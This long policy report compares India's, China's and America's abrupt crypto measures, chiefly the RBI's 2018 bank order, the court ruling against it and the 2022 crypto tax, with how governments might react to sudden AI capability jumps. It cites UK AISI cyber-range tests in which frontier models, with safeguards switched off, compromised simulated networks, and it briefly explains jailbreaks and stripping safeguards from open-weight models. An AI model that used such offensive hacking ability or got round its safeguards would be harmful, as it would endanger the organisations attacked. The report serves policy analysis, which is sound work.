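# Lessons from volatile cryptocurrency regulation for reacting to sudden AI capability jumps

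## Background: crypto, AI capability jumps and three ways a government can go wrong

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people own through entries on a shared ledger which no single institution runs. Bitcoin, the first, began in 2009, and for several years few governments took much notice of it, until prices rose. India, China and the United States then each tried to control the trade, partly through abrupt or improvised measures. India's central bank ordered banks to stop serving crypto businesses, China banned trading and mining, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets, sued crypto companies under laws from the 1930s. India's Supreme Court struck down the bank order, some Chinese trading and mining carried on, and a new US administration dropped many of the lawsuits.

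Governments now have a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. A model sometimes gains a dangerous skill sooner than officials expected, and they must respond quickly, often under laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 a US order took two models made by Anthropic offline for 18 days. Large states had earlier reacted in haste to crypto, another fast-moving technology, and enough time has passed to see how those reactions turned out.

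### Crypto-assets, exchanges and banks

A bitcoin payment works without a bank. The bitcoin's owner signs a message with a secret key, which is a long number, and sends it to a network of computers that each keep a copy of the ledger of payments. Some of these computers, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle. Solving it takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check a solution immediately. The winner adds the block to the ledger and receives newly created bitcoin plus fees.

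Mining is this computing work, and hashrate is the computing power that goes into it. The work protects the ledger because anyone trying to rewrite past payments would have to out-compute the honest miners. About every two weeks the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle, so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes even when hashrate changes. Miners need cheap electricity and specialised machines, which they can ship abroad.

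Most people don't use this machinery directly. They buy, sell and store crypto-assets through a company called an exchange. The customer usually sends rupees or dollars to the exchange's bank account, and the exchange credits the customer with bitcoin that it commonly keeps in its own custody. If the exchange fails, the customer may become one creditor among many.

This arrangement also gives governments some control. They cannot switch off the ledger, but they can instruct the banks, and without banks ordinary customers struggle to get money in or out. Such an indirect ban stops a legal activity by forbidding a supplier, such as a bank, to serve it. All bans suffer from leakage, the share of the banned activity that continues underground or moves to another country or product.

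Three price cycles pushed governments to act. Bitcoin cost about $1,000 at the start of 2017 and nearly $20,000 that December, then fell below $4,000 within a year. In 2021 it passed $60,000 in April, lost about half its value by the summer and reached a new peak near $69,000 in November. Large businesses failed as prices fell in 2022. TerraUSD, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, collapsed in May along with its sister token, wiping out about $40 billion, and FTX, one of the largest exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November. Rising prices drew in inexperienced buyers and fraudulent sales of new tokens, and officials in some countries worried about money evading currency controls. When prices fell, people lost money and regulators had to explain why they had not stepped in earlier.

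The main measures in the three countries came in this order:

| Date | Country | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2013 | China | The central bank and four ministries bar banks from bitcoin business |
| 25 July 2017 | United States | The SEC reports that some crypto-assets are securities, so that existing securities law covers them |
| 4 September 2017 | China | Regulators ban public sales of new tokens and stop platforms from exchanging tokens for ordinary money |
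| 6 April 2018 | India | The central bank orders banks to stop serving crypto businesses and gives them three months to end existing relationships |
| 4 March 2020 | India | The Supreme Court sets the order aside |
| 22 December 2020 | United States | The SEC sues Ripple, the company behind the token XRP |
| 21 May 2021 | China | A committee of the State Council, the central government, calls for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading |
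| 24 September 2021 | China | Ten state bodies publish a notice declaring crypto business illegal |
| 1 April 2022 | India | A 30% tax on crypto gains takes effect |
| 6 June 2023 | United States | The SEC sues Coinbase, the largest US exchange |
| 27 February 2025 | United States | The SEC drops its case against Coinbase |
| 18 July 2025 | United States | The president signs the GENIUS Act, a federal law on tokens meant to hold a fixed value against the dollar |

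### A capability jump, measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability jump is a new model's sudden gain in a skill that matters for safety or security, when that gain is larger or comes earlier than officials expected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, documented such a jump in detail in 2026. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that models try to break into, and records how far each model gets.

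The first of these that a model completed was "The Last Ones", a small network that takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was an easy target in some respects because it had no active defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it had already been given access.

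AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. AISI built Zero Energy to see whether a model could find a route that nobody had planted, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each model started on an attacker's machine with no login and had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the network's research section.

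On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved this cyber test in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than half the time and money GPT-6 Astra needed.

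*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion, and one of Windows' own defences was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they did not have to break through its outer layer. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, and Zero Energy had none. The result therefore does not give the odds of a successful attack on a well-staffed company. It is much better evidence of the change between model generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test.

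The danger from a skill like this depends on who can use it. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around them. A jailbreak gets a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent, so the strength of the safeguards matters as much as the skill. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker can no longer withdraw it and users can remove its safeguards. In tests covering the period up to February 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this finding did not show whether open-weight models would match the later jumps.

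### What officials could have known beforehand

They could see the direction well in advance. AISI measures a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, in hours of expert human work. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

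Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well past even the faster estimate, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a steeper trend. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more. By a rough calculation, going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but it happened in a little over six months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model at hacking when it was released, so the true break in the trend may be smaller.

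AISI could also no longer calculate a firm upper bound for the best models, because they succeeded so often and the longest task in its suite was 12 hours. Then a newer version of Mythos Preview, the same model at a later stage of training, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A government that waits for a product launch before reacting would have missed that gain.

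After the April result, AISI wrote that undefended ranges would soon be too easy and that it would build hardened ones, which it did. But when the two Astra models solved Zero Energy, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

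Harm outside the laboratory was even harder to foresee. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported the NCSC's annual warning in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Software makers were then fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC traced the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers were exploiting old,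 familiar weaknesses.

Officials in 2026 therefore knew that a jump was likely within months. They did not know its date or size, which company would produce it, or how soon criminals would benefit. They could prepare legal powers and emergency procedures, but they knew too little to write a detailed rule for a particular model.

### Three failures and how to test for them

A measure is an overreaction if it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose an activity would cause expected harm *D*, a ban costs *C*, and a share *L* of the harm continues elsewhere despite the ban (leakage). The ban is an overreaction if *C* is greater than *D* × (1 − *L*). With expected harm of 100 and leakage of 40%, a ban prevents 60, so a ban that costs 70 is an overreaction even though 70 is less than 100. Nobody can fill in these figures precisely for crypto or AI, but the formula shows what an official would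 have to estimate. The fair way to judge a decision is by the estimates available on the day it was made, because the outcome also depends on luck.

Paralysis means that no usable rule exists when the harm occurs. A rule is usable if it gives some authority the legal power to act at that point, and that authority can reach the people responsible before the damage is complete. A government that studies a danger and decides to leave it alone is not paralysed if it could still change its mind and act. Regulation by enforcement, which sets policy by suing or penalising firms under existing law without first writing rules, is a borderline case because an authority is acting, but firms may learn what the rule is only when a court applies it to them.

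A measure is legally fragile if it would not survive a court challenge. Indian courts apply a proportionality test, under which a restriction must have a proper aim, serve that aim, go no further than needed and bring benefits that justify the harm to rights. US courts set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary and capricious when it lacks adequate reasons or evidence. Both standards are harder to meet when officials act quickly, because they have less time to collect evidence or consider milder options. A measure that survives in court can still be harmful, and where courts rarely overrule the central government, as in China, the absence of a successful challenge is little evidence that a measure is good.

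A single measure can fail in more than one way. For example, a court may strike down an order that goes too far, leaving the government with no rule.

### The five parts of a measure

Any emergency measure has five working parts, and a fault in one can spoil the rest.

- The trigger is the event or evidence that set the government moving, such as a price crash or a test result.
- The legal authority is the statute or power that officials relied on, which may be decades older than the technology.
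- The instrument is what they did with that power. Examples are an order to banks, a lawsuit, or an "is informed" letter, a US Commerce Department notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction.
- The effect covers what happened to the danger and what the measure cost, leakage included.
- The exit is how the measure ended or could end: a court ruling, a withdrawal, a replacement law, or a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless somebody renews it.

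A measure's exit needs separate attention because the measure can end without losing in court. When a new administration drops its predecessor's lawsuits, no judge has found them unlawful, but the policy is gone and firms that planned around it have to make new plans.

### Existing comparisons

Direct comparisons of crypto policy with AI policy seem to be scarce. The closest recent work is *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 OECD working paper in which Paech and Cohen draw lessons for regulating digital technology from cases in the 2008 financial crisis and digital finance. The six challenges they identify include the information gap between supervisors and firms, and the way early decisions or delays lock in what comes later. They find close structural parallels between financial and digital regulation, but say the digital case is harder for reasons that include the speed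 of change and the opacity of algorithms.

Two of the lessons bear directly on sudden AI advances. In a summary of *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech contrasts the improvised handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, where authorities followed procedures prepared beforehand. He concludes that governments should plan for emergencies in advance. He also wants regulators to have the authority to act on forecasts of risk before harm appears. That would reduce paralysis but increase the danger of legal fragility, since a court may decide that a forecast is not enough evidence.

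As Paech himself points out, the banking comparison is limited because supervisors after 2008 at least agreed on their aim, financial stability, while governments disagree about what digital regulation is for. Bank supervisors also had licensed firms and long-established laws to work with. Officials facing bitcoin in 2017 first had to decide whether it was a currency, a commodity or a security, and so which authority was responsible for it. In that respect, they resembled officials facing a new AI model more than bank supervisors did.

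## India's 2018 order to banks and the judgment that struck it down

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, first discussed crypto-assets in a June 2013 report, almost five years before it moved against them in April 2018. In December 2013 it warned the public about hacking, price swings, money laundering and having no one to complain to when a payment went wrong. It issued further warnings in February and December 2017. Government committees also studied crypto-assets, and Justice Ramasubramanian described how one of them changed its position in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India*, the Supreme Court judgment of 4 March 2020. In November 2017 the committee's members, who came from two ministries, the RBI and the securities regulator, thought that a ban would be hard to enforce and could drive operators underground. In February 2018 the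 RBI's deputy governor argued for a ban, and the other members came to agree.

On 2 April 2018 the RBI emailed the government a note on the pros and cons of banning and regulating crypto-assets, and advised that either step would need backing in law. Without waiting for such a law, it announced on 5 April that it would stop banks from dealing with crypto, and it issued the order on 6 April.

### How the order worked

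The Reserve Bank of India's *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)* (2018) applied to all commercial and co-operative banks, two classes of smaller licensed bank, non-bank lenders and companies that run payment systems. It immediately barred them from dealing in crypto-assets or providing any service that helped others to do so. The order's examples of such services included opening or keeping accounts for exchanges, clearing and settling trades, lending against tokens or taking them as collateral, and moving money for crypto purchases or sales. Institutions that already had crypto customers had three months, until early July, to end those relationships.

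The RBI gave almost no reasons for the order. It cited its three public warnings and wrote that it had decided to act "in view of the associated risks". Its policy statement the day before was slightly fuller, mentioning consumer protection, market integrity and money laundering.

The RBI did not address the order to any exchange, and owning, buying or selling bitcoin stayed legal. It had no authority over the exchanges, but the Banking Regulation Act of 1949 allows it to give banks binding directions in the public interest and prohibit them from entering into whole classes of transaction. Statutes of 1934 and 2007 gave it powers over non-bank lenders and payment companies. The judges later wrote that the RBI's actual target was the trade in crypto-assets, which it could not lawfully restrict directly. It acted against the exchanges' bank accounts instead, which makes the order a clear case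 of an indirect ban.

### What happened to exchanges and their customers

An industry association challenged the order in court, as did a group of exchange companies with their founders and some traders. According to their filings, three exchanges alone had about 1.7 million verified users, held about Rs 13.65 billion of customers' money and handled trades of about Rs 50 billion a month, or roughly $750 million at 2018 exchange rates. The RBI's own figures showed more users, 5 million, but less trade, at Rs 1 billion a day or about Rs 30 billion a month.

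Zebpay, one of the major exchanges, told customers in June 2018 to withdraw their money before the deadline, according to Entrackr. In July it suspended deposits and withdrawals in rupees, and its daily trading volume fell about 96%, from $5 million to just over $200,000 (CryptoGlobe, *Major Indian Bitcoin Exchange Zebpay Shuts Down Due to Banking Freeze*, 2018). It closed the exchange on 28 September. *Zebpay Shuts Down Exchange Services as Regulation Bites* (Kimberley, 2018) attributed the decision to Zebpay's problems with banks and payments. At 4 p.m. that day, Zebpay cancelled all unfilled orders and returned the coins to customers' wallets, which continued to work.

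Counsel for the exchange companies told the court that another exchange had shut on 30 March 2019 and that two more had stopped operating. One of these two, Discidium Internet Labs, had asked its bank in May 2018 to close its account and pay out its balance of about Rs 120 million. The bank replied that it had referred the matter upwards, and 21 months later the company still did not have its money. The RBI told the court that it had never ordered a freeze. A bank that is unsure what its regulator wants has good reason to be stricter than required, so a regulator that imposes an indirect ban cannot fully control the damage.

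Some trading continued peer to peer. WazirX, an exchange that had opened a month before the order, launched a peer-to-peer service three days after the ban took effect, according to FactorDaily's *One of India's oldest cryptocurrency exchanges is shutting down*, and Koinex was another early adopter. In this kind of trade, the exchange matches a buyer with a seller and holds the coins until the buyer has paid the seller directly, from one private bank account to another. The RBI had told banks not to handle these payments either, but a bank can hardly tell them from a repaid loan or a gift. BloombergQuint's *The Curious Case Of Cryptocurrencies* described the order as cutting the link between ordinary money and crypto while peer-to-peer trade went on as before.

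After issuing the order, the RBI wrote in its 2017–18 annual report that trading might shift to peer-to-peer dealing, cash and offshore exchanges. In court, it cited the peer-to-peer services to show that it had not forced anyone to use cash. But those services still moved crypto money through the banks that the order was meant to protect, in a form that the banks could no longer recognise. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the trade moved.

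### The arguments that failed

In July 2018 the Supreme Court left the order in force until a final hearing, and in October it adjourned the case so that the government's committee could finish its work. The judgment came 23 months after the order and 17 months after Zebpay closed its exchange.

Most of the exchanges' arguments failed. The exchanges said that the RBI had no power over crypto-assets, because these were goods and the RBI's statutes dealt with currency, banks and payments. The judges found that courts and regulators abroad had classified bitcoin as property, a commodity, money and funds, and thought each description captured only part of it. They did not think they had to settle the matter, because some businesses accepted crypto-assets as payment, and anything that serves some of the functions of money may affect the systems the RBI is responsible for. The judges added that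 a power to regulate can include a power to prohibit, and that the RBI had in any case prohibited only banking services.

The exchanges also argued that the RBI had not properly considered the matter before declaring itself satisfied that action was necessary. The court answered by citing the events since 2013, including the reports, the warnings, the working group and the note of 2 April. The judges wrote that nobody required the RBI "either to write a thesis or to write a judgement".

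A related argument was that the order's text gave too little reasoning. Under an older Indian precedent, officials can defend an order in court only with the reasons they gave when they made it. The judges declined to apply that rule. They held that later material could count where a larger public interest was at stake, and they had themselves told the RBI in August 2019 to answer the exchanges point by point. The RBI did so that September, 17 months after the order.

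The court rejected claims of bad faith. It also rejected comparisons with more lenient countries, since it thought richer economies could absorb greater shocks. Nor did it accept that the RBI had reacted in a knee-jerk way while other Indian agencies waited. It said those agencies had different jobs and the RBI's policy decisions deserved deference.

### The proportionality test, step by step

The remaining challenge rested on Article 19(1)(g) of the constitution, which gives citizens the right to carry on a trade or business. Article 19(6) lets the state place reasonable restrictions on that right in the interests of the general public. Companies are not citizens, so the claim depended on the founders and shareholders who had joined the case. Hobbyists had no trade to protect, and professional traders could still swap one token for another or spend their coins. The exchanges, however, had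 suffered what the court called a "deadly blow". A business can hardly survive without a bank account, so the judges placed a heavy burden on the RBI to justify its order.

The judges took the proportionality test from *Modern Dental College*, a 2016 Supreme Court ruling. Its four steps are purpose, connection, necessity (no milder measure would do) and balance.

The judges did not work through these steps in order. They made no separate finding about the RBI's purpose, although they had already accepted that it had acted in good faith to protect the public. They recalled a warning from the 2016 ruling that a "ritualistic incantation" of money laundering is not enough to pass the test.

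The judges also made no formal finding on whether the order was connected to its aim, but their remarks on this point were unfavourable. They wrote that the RBI had wanted to curb trading but had hit the exchanges instead, and that people who wished to buy and sell without an exchange could still do so "merrily".

The judges found that the RBI had obviously not considered alternatives before issuing the order, which weakened its case that the order was necessary. They quoted a July 2018 report for the European Parliament that favoured anti-money-laundering rules and opposed cutting crypto businesses off from the financial system. In September 2019 the RBI did consider the safeguards that Discidium had proposed, including a monitoring dashboard for government agencies, identity checks using India's national ID system, minimum capital for exchanges and insurance of customers' coins. It rejected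 them all, saying that many needed action by other authorities and none made the coins themselves traceable. The judges chose not to examine these answers closely, so they never held that any particular less restrictive measure would have worked.

The court decided the case at the balance step, relying on three facts. The RBI had not found, in five years or more, that the exchanges had harmed the banks that served them. It maintained throughout that it had not banned crypto-assets. And a government committee had at first thought a ban too extreme and regulation sufficient.

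The judges' main objection was that the RBI had to show "at least some semblance of any damage" and had shown none. They wrote that the RBI's proper concern was the institutions it regulated, and that it had not claimed any of them had lost anything by having exchanges as customers. They relied on a 2013 ruling about a ban on dancing in bars, in which the court had asked for empirical data on harm.

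The draft bills weakened the RBI's case. The committee's 2018 draft would have allowed trading at recognised exchanges, with a registry of all holdings and transactions, which was evidence that officials had thought a milder system workable. In February 2019 the same committee recommended a bill to ban mining, holding, selling and using private crypto-assets. The two drafts showed that the government had no settled policy for the RBI to carry out. The judges concluded that they could not call the order proportionate when crypto-assets were legal, the RBI insisted it had not banned them and the government could not decide what to do about them.

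The judges set the order aside and told the RBI to have Discidium's money released with interest. Banks still cited the order to warn customers off crypto until the RBI told them to stop in 2021, NDTV reported.

### The RBI's best case

The RBI had a stronger case than the result suggests. A central bank fails at its job if it waits for banks to lose money before protecting them, and the court accepted this principle. The judges wrote that the RBI's power was "not merely curative but also preventive" and cited an earlier ruling that it need not wait for a run on a bank before intervening. They also took the market's growth seriously. If the RBI saw a parallel economy forming and cut that economy's link with the rupee, a court should not lightly overturn the decision.

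The RBI could add that it had issued public warnings, the mildest measure available, three times in four years while the trade kept growing. It pointed to a Rs 20 billion fraud called GainBitcoin and argued that bad experiences with crypto could damage public trust in electronic payments generally. It had given three months' notice. Its answer on alternatives also had some force, because a bank regulator cannot license exchanges, direct insurers or write new identity rules for companies outside its reach. If the other agencies would not act, the RBI could act only through the banks.

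The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had the power to act preventively, yet the court asked it to show "some semblance" of damage. Taken literally, these conflict, because harm that has already happened cannot be prevented. The court's demand makes more sense if it rested on the fact that banks had served crypto exchanges for years before the order. A real danger should have caused visible damage by then, so the absence of any reported loss was evidence that the risk to banks was modest. Officials facing a sudden jump in AI capability have no such period to examine, so a lack of past harm would be a much weaker argument against them.

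The RBI's defence also weakened its case. To prove that it had the power to issue the order, it argued that it was only protecting banks and had not interfered with crypto trading. Once the judges accepted this, they considered only harm to banks, which excluded the RBI's strongest evidence, the losses of ordinary people. This was inconsistent, because they had held earlier in the judgment that the public interest, which the RBI may protect, plainly includes people who use and trade crypto-assets.

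### Criticism of the judgment

Lawyers have criticized the court's reasoning from opposite directions. Semwal, in *Towards a Proportionate Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currencies*, argues that the court made its reasoning hard for later courts to follow by skipping the purpose and connection steps of the proportionality test. Semwal also argues that the court was too soft on the RBI because it accepted the bank's answers about alternatives without testing them. Semwal reads the judgment as settling that a comprehensive ban is not the least restrictive option, but the judges only cited the European report on that point and rested their conclusion on other grounds.

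An essay in Bar and Bench's *The Cryptocurrency Judgment* argues, to the contrary, that the court replaced the decision-maker's value judgment with its own. The balance step always carries that danger, since judges must decide how much weight a risk deserves and have no special skill at doing so. The court's use of the European report supports the complaint, because the report came out three months after the order and the RBI could not have consulted it. However, officials elsewhere had discussed milder controls for years.

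Dewan, who argued the case for the exchanges, and Naik, who assisted him, unsurprisingly defend the ruling in *Let's Trade Crypto*. They point out that the RBI had listed the same dangers in its warnings since 2013 and named no new one when it issued the order in April 2018. They conclude that the court now expects agencies not to make policy without reliable data, which is probably too broad given what the same court did the year after the ruling.

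### The same test in a pandemic

In *Akshay N Patel v Reserve Bank of India*, decided on 6 December 2021, the Supreme Court applied the four steps to another restriction enforced through banks, and this time the RBI won. Patel ran a company that traded in medicines and protective equipment. In 2020 he had a contract to buy equipment from a supplier in China and sell it to a buyer in the United States. The goods would never enter India, but the payments would go through his Indian bank and use Indian foreign exchange.

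The government had banned exports of protective equipment in a series of notices beginning on 8 February 2020. An RBI rule issued two weeks earlier allowed brokered trades like Patel's only in goods that Indian firms could lawfully import and export, so the export ban also stopped his deal. He asked his bank for the paperwork on 1 May and learned three days later that the RBI had refused permission.

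In *Akshay N Patel v. Reserve Bank of India*, Justice Chandrachud went through each step of the proportionality test and ruled against Patel. The rule's purpose was to keep enough equipment available to India in a pandemic, which Patel did not dispute. On connection, Patel argued that a sale from China to America did not reduce Indian stocks. The judge replied that International Monetary Fund accounting rules record such deals as exports of the broker's country, so treating them like exports made sense. On necessity, Patel suggested case-by-case exemptions, or a rule limited to goods that India did not allow in. The court rejected both, reasoning that every brokered sale reduced the world supply that India might need to buy from, and that a ban on exports alone would have let Indian foreign exchange help richer countries hoard. At the balancing step, the court deferred to the RBI and the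 government, and it warned that constitutional rights must not become "a weapon in the arsenal of private businesses" against regulation.

The court did not ask for much data. Chandrachud did not say how much equipment Indian brokers had diverted, or cite any instance in which India had tried to buy equipment and failed. If the judges in the crypto case had asked for as little, the RBI might well have won that one too. The pandemic surely explains part of the difference, since courts are reluctant to second-guess health measures during one, but the cases also differed in ways that officials can control.

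In 2020 the RBI was following government policy, because the government had banned the exports in published notices that Patel did not challenge. In 2018 the RBI acted against a business that the government had left legal and was still debating. Since 2000 the RBI had tied brokered trade to whether the goods could lawfully cross India's border, so it had not devised the trade rule for Patel's case. Patel also lost less, because he could still broker other goods, whereas an exchange cut off from banks could not do its ordinary business. The government loosened the export restriction as conditions changed, and by 25 August 2020 it allowed exports of 5 million masks a month and had lifted all limits on exporting medical coveralls. The 2018 order had no expiry date and no stated condition for lifting it.

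Indian law therefore does not always require past damage. A government can act on a danger that has not yet reached the people it is protecting if the danger is clear, the authorities agree and the restriction matches an existing policy. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two cases, decided by different judges.

### The record that could have saved the order

The RBI could have put most of what it lacked in court on file before 6 April 2018. Evidence from the banks would have been the most useful. The RBI could have asked them how many accounts exchanges held, how much money went through those accounts, and how many frauds, customer complaints and suspicious payments they had produced. It already had the legal power to demand this information, and three months of returns would probably have met a standard as low as "some semblance" of damage. If the returns had shown no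 problem, the RBI would have learned that a milder measure was enough.

The RBI also needed a comparison of alternatives written when it issued the order. Its answers of September 2019 contain much of that comparison. It could have written the same analysis in April 2018 and extended it to the options closest to its own powers, such as letting banks serve only exchanges that met set identity checks, or capping the amounts that customers could move. A short explanation of why each option would fail would have answered the finding that the RBI had considered no alternatives.

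The disagreement inside the government was harder to fix, because the RBI could not make ministers decide. But it could have allowed for that uncertainty by making the order temporary, so that it lapsed after, say, six or twelve months unless the government legislated or the RBI renewed it on fresh evidence. This sunset clause would have made the order easier to defend at the balance step and forced the RBI to check whether trade was simply moving to peer-to-peer services. The RBI could also have published wind-down instructions telling banks to release the balances of exchanges and their customers, so that a company like Discidium did not have to go to the Supreme Court to get its own money back.

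## India since 2020: a heavy tax and no law

When the Supreme Court set aside the RBI's order to banks in March 2020, the government already had a harsher measure, a draft ban bill from the committee whose change of mind had weakened the RBI's case. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Committee Report Summary*, the committee wanted to criminalize any activity connected with privately issued crypto-assets. BloombergQuint's *Government panel suggests ban on private cryptocurrencies* reported that the bill included prison terms.

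No minister introduced that bill. In early 2021 the government listed a successor on Parliament's agenda as a bill to prohibit all private cryptocurrencies, with some exceptions to promote the technology. The same bill reappeared on the agenda that November, and The Block's *Indian government is expected to introduce a crypto bill in Parliament* noted that the government had never presented the text. Officials then said they had merely carried the word "prohibit" over from the earlier listing. Business Standard reported that the finance secretary, T.V. Somanathan, and others said crypto-assets would never be legal tender but might become regulated assets that people could trade. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the lower house that the bill was in its last consultations before going to the cabinet. The session ended without the bill being introduced, and by then its title could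 have covered either a ban or a licensing law.

The tax went through quickly because it did not require anyone to decide whether to legalise or ban crypto. Sitharaman announced it on 1 February 2022 in the annual budget, which Parliament has to pass. She told Parliament that month that she was neither legalising crypto nor banning it, and that a decision on a ban would come after consultation.

### How the tax works

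Since 1 April 2022 India has taxed gains on crypto-assets at a flat 30%. Traders may subtract what the asset cost but no other expense, and may not set a loss on one token against a gain on another or against any other income. Since 1 July 2022 India has also required a 1% deduction from the price of each sale, known as tax deducted at source (TDS), which applies above a threshold of Rs 10,000, or about $120. When a sale takes place on an Indian exchange, the exchange normally deducts the tax and sends it to the tax office. Swapping one token for another counts as a sale.

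Suppose a trader buys bitcoin for Rs 100,000 and sells it for Rs 110,000. The exchange withholds 1% of the sale price, or Rs 1,100, towards the trader's tax. The tax on the gain is Rs 3,000, leaving aside a small surcharge, so the trader still owes Rs 1,900. If the trader then loses Rs 10,000 on another token, the two trades together have made no profit, but the tax is still Rs 3,000.

The 1% is an advance payment, and the tax office refunds any excess after the trader files a return for the year. On a sale with a gain below about 3.4%, the deduction is larger than the tax on that gain, and frequent traders often work on margins thinner than that. Their difficulty is that the money is missing in the meantime. A trader who puts the same capital back into the market after every sale, at unchanged prices, has 0.99 to the power *n* of it left after *n* sales while refunds are pending:

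| Sales | Capital still available |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 90% |
| 50 | about 61% |
| 100 | about 37% |

Someone who makes five sales a day reaches the last row in under three weeks, and the refund may take a year or more. Traders who owe tax on other income are hurt less, because they can count the deductions against that tax. Someone who buys bitcoin once and sells it three years later is barely affected by the 1% deduction. The deduction therefore falls hardest on rapid traders, which may have been partly the intention. But these traders can also move most easily to a foreign exchange that deducts nothing.

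### Where the trading went

Indian exchanges lost business at once. In April 2022 the head of WazirX, then the country's largest exchange, told Fortune (2022) that volumes on Indian exchanges had dropped 30% to 40% in two to three weeks. The tax was not the only cause. Banks were also refusing to pass payments to exchanges because they were unsure of the rules, two years after the court had struck down the order that told them to refuse. *A new tax in the world's largest crypto market has derailed trading* (McGregor, 2022) reported that WazirX's volume then fell 68% in the first four days of the 1% deduction. That is a short window, and some customers had presumably sold early to beat the deadline.

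 The 68% figure may therefore overstate the lasting loss.

The main attempts to measure the shift come from the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in Delhi. In its first study, published in January 2023, Esya estimated that trades worth $3.85 billion moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022, according to Forkast. Foreign platforms' share of Indian volume rose from 50% in November 2021 to 67.6% in October 2022, Quartz reported. Half the trade was already abroad before the tax, and the global market was also slumping. Esya also projected that Indian exchanges would lose $1.2 trillion of trade over four years. This projection deserves little weight because it implies a loss of about $300 billion a year, nearly 60 times the pace Esya had just estimated.

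The second study, Esya Centre's *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source*, came out in November 2023 and used more evidence. Its author, Vikash Gautam, analysed weekly active users, app downloads and web traffic with a method called change-in-change. This method compares the change in an outcome for a group affected by a policy with the change for an unaffected group, and treats the difference as the policy's effect. Gautam concluded that the deduction had driven 3 to 5 million Indian users to offshore platforms since it was announced. The method gives a wrong estimate if the policy also affects the comparison group, as it would if that group included foreign exchanges gaining India's lost customers.

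Gautam also used transaction volumes from 13,000 peer-to-peer traders to estimate the lost tax. The government had collected Rs 2.58 billion through the deduction, 97% of it from Indian exchanges, according to Business Today's *Up to 5 million crypto users shifted to offshore trading platforms* (2023). Offshore trades yielded about Rs 70 million, or 0.2% of the Rs 35 billion due on them. At a rate of 1%, those figures imply roughly 14 times as much trade offshore as on Indian exchanges. Esya's third report, in December 2024, put the uncollected tax since July 2022 at more than Rs 60 billion, according to IFC Review's *India risks losing $2b in tax revenue* (2024).

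Better enforcement would not have brought in these sums, because people who had to give up 1% on every sale would have traded far less, as the table above suggests, and much of the taxable trade would have disappeared. Part of the evidence was a survey of executives at seven Indian exchanges, who stood to gain from a lower deduction. They named the deduction as the main reason for offshore trading and wanted it cut to, for example, 0.01%. ThePrint's *Govt's 1% TDS on crypto transactions led to Rs 3,500 revenue loss* (2023) described Esya as a not-for-profit, but that does not show who paid for the research.

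It is still credible that the tax pushed some trading offshore. The deduction made Indian exchanges worse than foreign ones for active traders, and tax officials, who have no reason to side with the exchanges, have also complained about offshore trading. How much of the shift the tax caused remains uncertain.

### Registration without a regulator

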